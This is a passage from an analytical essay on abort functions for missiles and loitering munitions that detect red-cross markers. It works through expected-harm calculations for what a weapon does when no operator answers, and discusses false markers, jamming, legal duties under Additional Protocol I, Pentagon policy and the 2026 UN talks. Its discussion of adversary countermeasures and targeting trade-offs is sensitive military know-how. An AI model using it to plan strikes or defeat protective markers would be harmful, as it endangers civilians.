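| Abort unless told to continue | 0.5 + (9.5 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 1.07 | 99.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 51.9 | 53.5 + 51.9 = 105.4 |
| Automatic abort | 0.5 | 99.9 | 25 + 99.9 = 124.9 |

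Most of the difference between the first two designs comes from unanswered requests. If the weapons continue when nobody answers, they hit 3.8 protected sites that they had recognised. If they abort, they spare those sites but give up about 40 lawful attacks. When one protected site is weighted as heavily as 50 lawful attacks, sparing the sites matters almost five times as much as losing the attacks.

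The second design beats the automatic abort by much less. By answering, the person saves about 48 lawful attacks from being aborted, but also mistakes some real markers for false alarms, so 0.57 of a protected site is lost on average. If the person missed more than about 17% of real markers instead of 10%, the automatic abort would be the better design. An operator worn down by months of false requests might well miss that many.

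Fixed percentages are also a simplification. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that no weapon has a single reliability figure, because its performance depends on where it is and who is using it. A rifle that works well in a temperate forest may jam in a sandy desert. Similarly, nearly every answer might arrive in time over open water, but hardly any near a jammer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as a way to operate where communications are degraded or denied, so 60% may be too high for them. At 20%, the first design would cost about 418 and the second about 118.

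### Why false markers change the ranking

If the enemy puts false markers on 5% of its military targets, false alarms rise from about 100 to about 569. The next table shows the total harm if the person still recognises 80% of these alarms as false. Its last column counts the harm of hitting a protected site double.

| Design | No false markers | False markers on 5% of military targets | The same, with a site counted as 100 |
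|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Continue unless told to abort | 256 | 312 | 555 |
| Abort unless told to continue | 105 | 350 | 403 |
| Automatic abort | 125 | 594 | 619 |

With false markers, continuing on silence becomes the cheapest design, and the automatic abort becomes worse than having no safeguard. To see why, suppose that an alarm has a probability *p* of being real. Continuing the attack then costs 50 × *p* on average, and aborting costs 1 × (1 − *p*). The two are equal when

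*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + 50) ≈ 2%

Above this break-even probability, aborting has the lower expected loss. Without false markers, 8.7% of alarms are real, so a weapon that gets no answer should abort. False markers reduce that share to 1.6%, in which case the weapon should continue. Continuing becomes the better response to silence when the enemy has put false markers on about 4% of its targets.

The weapon should follow a person's answer whether or not there are false markers. If the person judges a marker to be real, the probability that it is real rises to 30% without false markers and to 7% with them, both well above 2%. If the person judges it to be false, the probability falls to about 1% without false markers and 0.2% with them. False markers therefore change only what the weapon should do when nobody answers.

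But 80% is probably too optimistic for false markers. A person can tell a skylight from a red cross, but a cross carefully painted on an ammunition store looks just like a real one. If the person believed 90% of false markers, as with real ones, the costs of the three designs would be about 511, 549 and 594. An army with no safeguard would do slightly better than the best of them, at 500.

In this example, countermeasures greatly weaken the moral case for the automatic abort, although Galliott and Scholz conclude that countermeasures leave it "undiminished". Their rule that weapons ignore markers the planners expect restores much of that case. If the planners found 80% of the false markers before launch, and the person recognised 80% of the remaining false alarms, the losses from the three designs would be about 266, 152 and 215. Aborting on silence would again have the lowest loss.

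The number of false markers would also depend on how the weapons react to them. With these assumptions, a false marker saves its target from 95% of weapons that abort automatically, 49% of those that abort on silence and 11% of those that continue on silence. The 5% figure for false markers is therefore probably too low for the automatic abort and too high for the weapon that continues on silence. Jamming increases the difference between aborting and continuing on silence. If the enemy blocks the link near a false marker, the weapon that aborts on silence turns away as often as the automatic one. The weapon that continues ignores the false marker, but it would also ignore a real red cross on a nearby hospital.

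### Circling while waiting

A loitering munition can delay the decision by circling. Suppose that a few extra minutes raise the share of requests answered in time from 60% to 90%. Without false markers, the loss from continuing when nobody answers falls from 256 to 133, and the loss from aborting falls from 105 to 96. With false markers on 5% of targets, the losses are 218 and 227, close enough that the choice between the two rules hardly matters. These figures leave out the weapons that air defences would shoot down and the targets that would drive away in the meantime. The munition still needs a rule for what to do if nobody has answered when its fuel or battery runs low.

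Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, argues that a loitering munition should lose permission to attack when its link fails or its sensors become unreliable. He discusses the objection that an enemy could then create a sanctuary by jamming continuously, and replies that keeping full permission "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The munition could still be allowed to navigate, follow its target, move elsewhere or return to a designated area. It might also be allowed to attack some targets if several independent sensors on board agreed about them.

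Oktenli focuses more on how the weapon regains permission to attack. If a single good reading could restore it, an enemy could use short bursts of interference to switch the weapon between attacking and holding back. He recommends that permission shrink at once but return only after lasting evidence, independent confirmation or new input from an operator. Engineers call this idea hysteresis and also use it to stop a heating system from switching on and off whenever the temperature hovers around its setting.

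Under this rule, a munition circling over a possible red cross would not restart its attack because a puff of smoke hid the cross in one image, since the previous ten images showed it. The rule suits weapons that can wait. A cruise missile 3 kilometres from the warehouse has no time to gather more evidence, so if it loses permission to attack, it has to abort.

### Can a hospital be worth fifty missions?

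The choice between the two silence rules depends on the figure of 50, which nobody can measure. With false markers on 5% of targets, the rules do equally well if hitting a protected site counts as about 60 lost attacks. If the figure is lower, the weapon should continue on silence, and if it is higher, the weapon should abort. It is hard to imagine how an army could show that 50 was right and 70 was wrong, though they lead to opposite rules. At 100, aborting on silence is clearly better, as the last column of the table shows.

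Protected sites and lost attacks also vary in how much they matter. A protected site might be an empty aid post or a ward with 200 patients, and a lost attack might leave a few crates of ammunition intact or allow a rocket launcher to fire on a town. An average hides these differences, though planners could use different figures for different missions.

A more basic objection is that patients' lives shouldn't be weighed against military missions. Many people believe that patients have a right not to be attacked, and that no number of successful strikes can justify violating it. But any silence rule has to weigh them against each other. If an army lets its missiles continue on silence when there are no false markers, it is acting as if a protected site were worth less than about 10.5 lost attacks. An absolute ban on risking patients' lives wouldn't help. In the example, it would rule out all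 10,000 attacks, because each has a 0.1% chance of heading for a protected site before any detector is switched on.

The objection is much stronger when somebody knows what the site is. The calculation only compares ways of handling uncertain alarms, so a commander can't use it to work out how much military gain would justify attacking a working hospital.

Soldiers may also depend on the strike. If a mortar is shelling a platoon, aborting the attack on the mortar could get several people killed, so counting a lost attack as 1 would be far too low. In the example without false markers, continuing when nobody answers becomes the better rule once a lost attack counts as about 5.

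An army could therefore decide for each mission what the weapon should do if nobody answers. The missile flying to the warehouse would abort, because the ammunition will probably still be there tomorrow, while a munition defending a surrounded platoon might continue. But commanders have an incentive to call every mission urgent, so someone other than the person requesting the strike should probably approve any exception that lets a weapon continue.

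### Mistakes that can be repaired

The usual argument for aborting when in doubt is that an army can correct a mistaken abort by checking the building and attacking again, but it can't bring back patients killed in a mistaken strike.

A missile also has no life of its own to protect. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, a robot can hold its fire when in doubt, whereas a human might rightly lean towards self-defence. A missile that aborts takes no risk comparable to that of a soldier, who may be shot while waiting to see whether a stranger is armed.

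This is a good reason to treat hitting a protected site as much worse than losing an attack, but it doesn't determine how much worse. If only one alarm in a million were real, very few people would want the weapon to abort every time. And when false markers are common, the army may not be able to make up for a mistaken abort by firing again, because the second missile will detect the same painted cross as the first. The army would need new reconnaissance or a person with a clear picture.

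Some wrong aborts are also irreversible. If a missile aborts its attack on a mobile launcher, the launcher may fire before a second missile arrives, and debris from the first may fall on somebody. Holding fire against attacking drones can also lead to deaths, and the drones that get through can hit hospitals. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* describes how, during a mass drone attack, requiring a person to approve every interception could lead to more civilian and military casualties than letting a supervised system fire within fractions of a second.

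That example is about approving attacks rather than calling them off, and an interceptor aimed at a drone in the air will seldom encounter a red cross. But it shows that the argument depends on what the weapon is for. The argument is strongest for a planned strike on a building that will still be there later, and weakest for a weapon used to stop an incoming attack.

### Would the safeguard encourage riskier launches?

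If planners expect the missile to abort if it detects a red cross, they may check their targets less carefully or launch strikes they would otherwise have rejected. Economists call this risk compensation and have long debated whether it makes people drive faster in safer cars.

In the example, weapons that abort when nobody answers hit 1.07 protected sites instead of ten, so mistaken attacks on marked sites would have to increase more than ninefold to cancel the benefit for those sites. If the weapons continue when nobody answers, such attacks would only have to double.

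Careless planning would also endanger unmarked places, which the detector can't protect. Suppose that besides the ten attacks aimed at marked sites, another 100 of the 10,000 are mistakenly aimed at unmarked homes and shops. If carelessness raised that number by 10%, the weapons would hit ten more unmarked places, which is more than the roughly nine marked sites that the safeguard spares.

No trials of such missiles have been reported, so there is no evidence of how planners would behave. An army could reduce the risk by keeping its planning standards unchanged and not counting the detector as a precaution when it approves a strike. It could also investigate every abort over a real marker as a planning failure that nearly killed people. Planners who had to explain each of these aborts would have less reason to rely on them. The army should also track mistaken strikes on unmarked places, which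 its count of aborts wouldn't include.

### Most civilians have no marker

The three safeguards don't protect most of the civilians whom a weapon might kill, because homes, markets and commuter trains carry no emblem. Critics could add that armies using an emblem detector learn to treat everything without an emblem as a lawful target.

The first point is true but doesn't count against sparing the hospitals. If everything else stays the same, the missile's ability to recognise a red cross doesn't make the family any worse off. The second is a serious danger, and another reason not to show the operator a "no marker found" message.

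Galliott and Scholz would also program weapons with the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. This could have protected the school in Minab, which apparently had no emblem, but only if the school had been on the list. A list drawn from the same outdated intelligence as the target would have contained the same mistake, while one from the education ministry or an aid agency would have been more likely to include the school.

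A weapon that can contact an operator could also send a request whenever it detected people near a target that planners expected to be empty, whether or not there was a marker. That would produce far more requests, many of them about soldiers or guards, and the break-even calculation would apply to them as well. Detecting people would be a poor basis for an automatic abort, since an enemy could protect any target by posting a few people outside it.

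### Who is responsible when the missile disobeys?

Galliott and Scholz describe a weapon that can "disobey a target order" by following an earlier instruction. Engineers programmed it to abort when it recognised an unexpected marker, the army accepted that design, and the commander should have known about it when giving the order. Galliott and Scholz don't expect machines to bear moral responsibility in the near future. In their view, the weapon carries out value judgements that people have built into its design and code.

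Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that commanders remain legally responsible for the systems they use, but that accountability becomes less clear when weapons select and attack targets without human input. It lists the engineers, the manufacturer, the commander and the state as parties who might be to blame. A rule for what the weapon does when nobody answers should be easier to trace to a person than an unexpected targeting decision, because somebody chose the rule before launch and could have signed for it.

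Suppose the missile recognises the cross on the warehouse, sends a request, gets no answer and hits the medical team. Where links often fail, this outcome is predictable, so whoever decided that the missile should continue without an answer can't call it a freak accident. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a similar argument about missiles that home in on the strongest radio signal. If someone fires one where civilian transmitters are operating, it may hit one of them while working exactly as designed, and the fault lies with the person who used it there.

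Suppose the missile aborts because it mistakes a red shop sign for a protected marker, and the launcher it was meant to destroy kills twenty people. The commander gave a lawful order, and the operator never received the request. If the detector performed as well as it did in tests, probably nobody is at fault, and the army accepted the risk of such deaths when it chose to have the missile abort if nobody answers. If someone exaggerated the test results or loaded the wrong list of expected markers, that person bears much of the blame.

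An operator who sees the request and lets time run out is harder to judge. The silence rule treats hesitation as a decision to abort under one design and to strike under another. The Department of Defense requires weapon interfaces to be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions the operator must take and which the system will take. An abort request should therefore state what the missile will do if the operator doesn't answer in time. The log should also record whether the request reached the operator's screen, so investigators can tell an operator who froze from one who never saw the picture.

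## What law and policy require

A court would also care whether an abort request reached anybody's screen, because the main legal duty to call off an attack depends on what somebody knew. The duty comes from Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty whose annex lists lights and radio signals for medical transports. Under that article, "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as hospitals do), or that the attack would cause civilian harm out of proportion to its military value.

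### Apparent to whom?

The rule doesn't specify to whom it must become apparent that an attack should be cancelled. The preceding rules, on preparing an attack, apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the protocol, the duty to cancel is broader and falls mainly on the people carrying out the attack. In the 1970s that often meant a pilot who could see the target, but in the warehouse example only the missile's camera has the target in view.

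On a narrow reading, nothing has become apparent in that case. The laws of war bind people and states. The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets in Geneva, provisionally agreed on this point in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that its chair updated during the talks. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it added that the duty to cancel extends only to people with the authority and the practical possibility to do so. A crew with no radio link to its missile does not have that possibility.

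The narrow reading would reward an army for keeping its operators uninformed. A missile that recognised red crosses and discarded the result would create no duty to cancel the attack, while one that sent the picture to an operator would. A broader reading treats the sensor as part of the attacker's equipment, so the attacker counts as knowing what it detects. This works well for an abort request that reached the operator's screen, since the operator has the duty even if they ignore the screen. It is harder to apply to a missile that nobody can communicate with, because no person could have used the information.

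Article 57 narrows this gap because it also imposes duties before launch. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and take constant care to spare civilians. Someone decides in advance what the missile will do if it recognises a red cross and no operator responds, and a court could examine that decision as a precaution. If an army has two equally effective missiles and only one can abort when it recognises a red cross, a planner with a weeks-old picture of a town would need a good reason to choose the other. But no treaty requires a state to develop a missile that can do this.

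The word "apparent" also sets a threshold. At the alarm rates assumed earlier, about one abort request in twelve concerns a real protected site. That makes protection possible but hardly apparent, so an alarm alone probably wouldn't oblige the operator to abort, though seeing a cross in the picture might. In doubtful cases, the protocol also requires attackers to presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a house or school, is not in military use. That rule supports aborting when nobody answers the request, although it applies less clearly to a warehouse than to a school.

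### How long must people be able to intervene?

Governments argued about this in Geneva on 1 September 2026. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026) is an unofficial transcript of the discussion produced by speech-recognition software, so its wording may contain mistakes.

Norway argued that the duty of constant care requires attackers to reassess an attack as circumstances change, so a decision before launch is not always enough. It wanted people to remain able to act on that reassessment. Singapore objected to a similar Irish proposal that would have required this ability "throughout the operation of the system". An air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, and Singapore doubted that a human could intervene meaningfully in that time. Israel wanted the text to recognise that people can also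 exercise judgement through a weapon's design and mission planning.

Pakistan's delegate distinguished between care, a standard of conduct, and capacity, an ability to act. If the law required only care, a commander who had prepared the attack diligently would have done enough, whatever the weapon could do. This distinction is central to the disagreement over a missile without a link, because its commander may have been very careful, yet nobody can act on what the camera shows.

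An automatic abort is a partial solution. If people decide before launch that the missile must not hit a building with an unexpected red cross, the software can carry out that decision after the last contact with the missile. Finland came closest to this idea when its delegate said that every weapon has a point of no return for human control, but that onboard software could abort an attack "at any point". That is too optimistic, because the cruise missile in the worked example can no longer avoid the roof once it is much less than 500 metres away. An automatic abort also leaves out reassessment, because the software applies only earlier decisions and can't recognise a clinic it wasn't designed to detect.

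The United States and Türkiye are not parties to Additional Protocol I, but customary law, which comes from the consistent practice of states, still binds them. The ICRC states the customary rule as a duty to do "everything feasible" to cancel the attack, a qualification that the treaty's wording does not contain.

### What a red cross proves

An emblem shows that a place is protected but doesn't create the protection, so failing to detect one doesn't make an attack lawful. A hospital is protected because it cares for the wounded and sick. When states amended the protocol's annex in 1993, they added a reminder that its rules on lights, signals and emblems don't themselves establish a right to protection. The Kunduz hospital had legal protection even though it had no recognised emblem that the crew could readily see. The World Central Kitchen cars were also protected, although they carried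 only a charity's logo.

A cross on an ammunition store doesn't make the store a hospital. But the cross is still evidence of protected status, and an attacker who sees it has to find out more before dismissing it.

A real hospital can lose its protection if people use it to commit acts harmful to the enemy, such as firing from its windows. Even then, the Geneva Conventions normally require the attacker to warn the people inside, set a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and wait to see whether they comply. Lawyers generally accept that troops who come under fire from a hospital may shoot back without waiting. The conventions also list acts that do not count as harmful, including treating wounded soldiers and storing small arms taken from them. Rifles at a hospital door are therefore weak evidence that the hospital has lost its protection, which is a problem for any system that decides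 by detecting weapons. Even after protection ends, the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to the patients.

The warning rule gives Galliott and Scholz a better argument than the ones in their article. Their software aborts only for markers that the planners didn't expect. If the planners didn't know about a hospital, they almost certainly didn't warn it, so a real hospital with an unexpected red cross will nearly always still be protected, even if someone has misused it. Adding a hospital to the list of expected markers switches off the abort, so under the same rule planners should not list a working hospital until someone has given the warning and the time limit has passed.

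### Improper use and perfidy

Article 38 of Additional Protocol I forbids any improper use of the red cross emblem. Article 37 separately forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary's trust in legal protection with the intention of betraying it. Galliott and Scholz do not distinguish the two offences when they treat an enemy who puts a red cross on a military target as guilty of perfidy.

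| Situation | Is the place protected from attack? | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| Working hospital, no emblem | Yes | None |
| Ammunition store with a red cross | No | Improper use |
| Marked hospital with soldiers firing from it | Normally until they ignore a warning | Improper use |
| Gunmen hide in a marked van and shoot a patrol that lets them approach | No | Improper use and perfidy |

Someone who paints a cross on an ammunition store to keep missiles away has killed nobody, so the act falls under Article 38 alone. The protocol makes perfidious use of the emblem a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the use causes death or serious injury. The International Criminal Court's statute covers improper use of the emblem only if it has one of the same results. Falsely marking the store is still illegal, but it is much less likely to lead to a trial, which weakens Galliott and Scholz's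 argument that fear of exposure would deter cheats.

It's less clear whether deceiving only a machine counts as perfidy. Suppose the enemy uses a false beacon to make an armed drone stop defending a platoon, then overruns the platoon. The drone is incapable of trust, but the commander who set it to obey beacons relied on the law much as the patrol did when it let the van approach. A court could reasonably treat this as perfidy, though the drafters of Article 37 were thinking of people.

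Article 38 protects the emblems, signs and signals that the Geneva Conventions and the protocol provide for, including the annex's blue lights and radar codes. Hinck and colleagues' certified beacon is a new kind of marker and isn't among them. For other markers, Article 38 forbids only deliberate misuse, and only if the marker is internationally recognized. States that want weapons to respond to a beacon should therefore add it to the annex first, so that faking it is clearly illegal.

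### Does an abort function need a legal review?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't mention modifications, but the ICRC's guide to these reviews treats a modified weapon as new if the change alters its function.

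The experts' draft of December 2025 would have states review changes to autonomous weapons that have a "significant impact" on how the weapons identify, select and engage targets, or on their expected effects. According to another United Nations transcript, on 2 September 2026 Britain preferred "material impact" as the more familiar standard in legal reviews. Ukraine opposed merging this provision with the one on new weapons, arguing that the separate rule for modifications was a safeguard against misuse. Ukraine also said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures and some parties to it have none.

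An abort function would probably meet either standard, because it changes when the weapon completes an attack. A destruct charge changes where the debris lands, and a diverted missile comes down somewhere its planners may not have checked. A manufacturer might object that software that can only prevent strikes can't make a lawful weapon unlawful, but that overlooks these effects. A reviewer should ask about both, and about the silence rule.

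Most missiles with an abort function would pass the legal review, because reviewers decide whether the law prohibits the weapon, not whether it is the best available. Updating the list of hospitals afterwards is ordinary maintenance, but retraining the detector could change what makes the weapon abort, so it probably warrants a new review.

The draft's provisions might not cover the missile in the example because it isn't an autonomous weapon, but Article 36 isn't limited to autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the experts from a coalition of campaign groups, recommended turning the draft's section on reviews and testing into binding obligations.

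### The Pentagon's directive

American policy is more specific about ending attacks than any treaty. The Department of Defense's 2023 policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it also applies to a missile whose target a human chose. It requires a weapon that can't stay within its commander's limits to "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", so the weapon must end the engagement if the operator doesn't respond.

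But the directive doesn't require the commander's limits to include protected markers. If a commander set limits only on time and area, a missile could detect a red cross on a building and still strike it while staying within both limits.

The directive also requires tests against adversaries who use realistic countermeasures, which for an emblem detector should include false red crosses. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and before use. Adding an abort function to a semi-autonomous missile wouldn't require this approval, because the missile still wouldn't choose its own targets.

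Two developments in 2026 bear on the directive, though neither amends it. The April revision of targeting doctrine describes looser supervision, with future systems in which a person only monitors what AI has started. In the second, recounted by Varella (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, the Pentagon pressed the AI company Anthropic to relax contract terms that forbid using its model in fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a supply chain risk. Hours later OpenAI announced its own agreement, whose alleged wording rules out using its AI to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control".

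That condition may exclude very little. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which is not obviously the same as human control. The department can also rewrite its own policy without asking Congress, so a safeguard that depends on such a policy is easier to remove than one in a treaty or statute.

### What "and/or" permits

The Geneva experts work under the CCW, the UN convention whose 1996 protocol limits landmines. They spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on autonomous weapons. Under their draft of 18 December 2025, states should ensure that these weapons can "be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation.

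"And/or" lets a state give operators a way to deactivate the weapon, build in an automatic mechanism, or do both. Operator control alone would leave a drone with no means of stopping once jamming cut its link. If the state built in only the automatic mechanism, nobody could call the weapon off after launch.

In the draft, "in a timely manner" applies only to deactivation. A weapon that destroyed itself after 15 days would satisfy the wording, but that would be too late to protect a hospital ten seconds away. The draft also doesn't call for a protected marker to trigger the mechanism, so a timer or a low battery would be enough. It uses "should" for the whole measure, which makes it a recommendation rather than a requirement.

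By September 2026 the wording had changed. In the debate on 1 September, delegates from the United Arab Emirates, Ecuador and Sri Lanka all described a measure under which weapons could be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner. If they described it accurately, the text no longer offered a choice between timely deactivation and a mechanism with no time limit.

| Autonomous weapon | December 2025 draft | September 2026, as delegates described it |
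|---|---|---|
| An operator can deactivate it in time | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Nobody can reach it, but it aborts in time over a red cross | Satisfied | Probably satisfied |
| Nobody can reach it, and it self-destructs after 15 days | Satisfied | Probably not satisfied |
| Nobody can reach it, and it has no mechanism | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |

The second row is uncertain because the delegates didn't say who or what has to neutralise the weapon. If a person has to do it, an automatic abort wouldn't be enough.

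The United States objected to the word "timely", arguing that humanitarian law sets no abstract time limits on how weapons operate. It proposed measures, "to the extent feasible", to neutralise or deactivate a weapon that no longer served its military purpose, borrowing from the CCW's rules on mines. That test suits a forgotten mine better than a missile approaching a hospital, because hitting the warehouse would still serve the purpose of the attack if it held ammunition as well as patients.

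A second American proposal came much closer to providing for an abort because, unlike the December draft, it described calling off an attack as well as switching off a weapon. It called for feasible measures to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement", or to monitor the weapon and intervene, where the rules on attacks made this necessary. The word "feasible" weakened the proposal, since the American delegate added that such measures are sometimes not feasible, and an army could make them infeasible by buying weapons without a communications link.

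China suggested that developers build in deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", and mentioned small weapons that deactivate themselves when they lose their connection. The ICRC answered such proposals by saying that the draft's measures were already a minimum and would become meaningless if states treated them as optional. Australia, Canada and Israel opposed requiring every measure in every case.

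### The final report

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report's official date is Friday 4 September, but delegates adopted it early on the 5th. The chair had asked them on Friday evening to "stop the clock", according to the UN transcript.

The deactivation measure probably survived, though perhaps with further changes. When the chair described his main changes to the draft on 3 September, he did not mention deleting it, according to the United Nations transcript. He split the first measure in two, which would have moved deactivation from fourth place to fifth. That fits with a remark Türkiye made just before adoption, which seems to treat the fourth measure as being about changes to a weapon's mission. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) does not include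 deactivation in its list of what the final text lost. The exact wording is still uncertain because delegates kept negotiating for another day and a half after the chair presented the draft.

Human Rights Watch lists several deletions from the report that matter for aborts. The report no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, which is when designers have to build in an abort function. It also no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, so a state could install a self-destruct mechanism that failed as often as the bomblets in Lebanon without breaching any reliability standard in the text. According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on changes to widely supported provisions.

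The chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons from the draft because some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and using "should" instead risked weakening existing duties. Switzerland and Austria called the revised draft a minimum basis for moving forward.

### Who wants binding rules

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes beyond existing law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), it asked states to keep the control measures, ban autonomous weapons that target people, and restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. Under the last rule, an autonomous weapon couldn't attack a warehouse, because a warehouse becomes a military objective only through its use. This would prevent, even without a detector, many attacks on buildings that have quietly become clinics.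 It wouldn't protect an armoured ambulance that looks just like a troop carrier, and it wouldn't affect a missile aimed at a building that a person had chosen.

In *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Human Rights Watch joined Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots in calling for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new CCW protocol. By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. But the CCW works by consensus, so any one party can stop negotiations from starting.

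The United States opposes binding rules and has resisted the term "human control". Varella reports that in March it proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, and that many delegations replied that this would not protect civilians. The American position allows for aborts as one precaution among several but does not require them.

Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions or bans. A week after the report's adoption, its delegate said that human control was important but that each state should decide on the forms and methods of that control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention on*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce the harm done in war. If so, a weapon that spares a hospital would be a good example, but Russia's position would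 not require any state to build one.

Türkiye joined the consensus on the report with reservations. It declared that the text created no new legal obligations and that even passages containing "must" bound each state only to its existing duties. It also declared that people do not need constant direct control over a weapon, and it opposed using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument.

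### Two more years

The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. The parties gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. The conference chose the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS.

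Anews reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to an October resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

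The group can now return to the deactivation measure with better material than the December draft. It could combine the American wording on cancelling an engagement with a requirement that the capability still work when the link fails. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, states will still have to agree on the text. Under the convention, a protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have consented to it and binds only the states that join.
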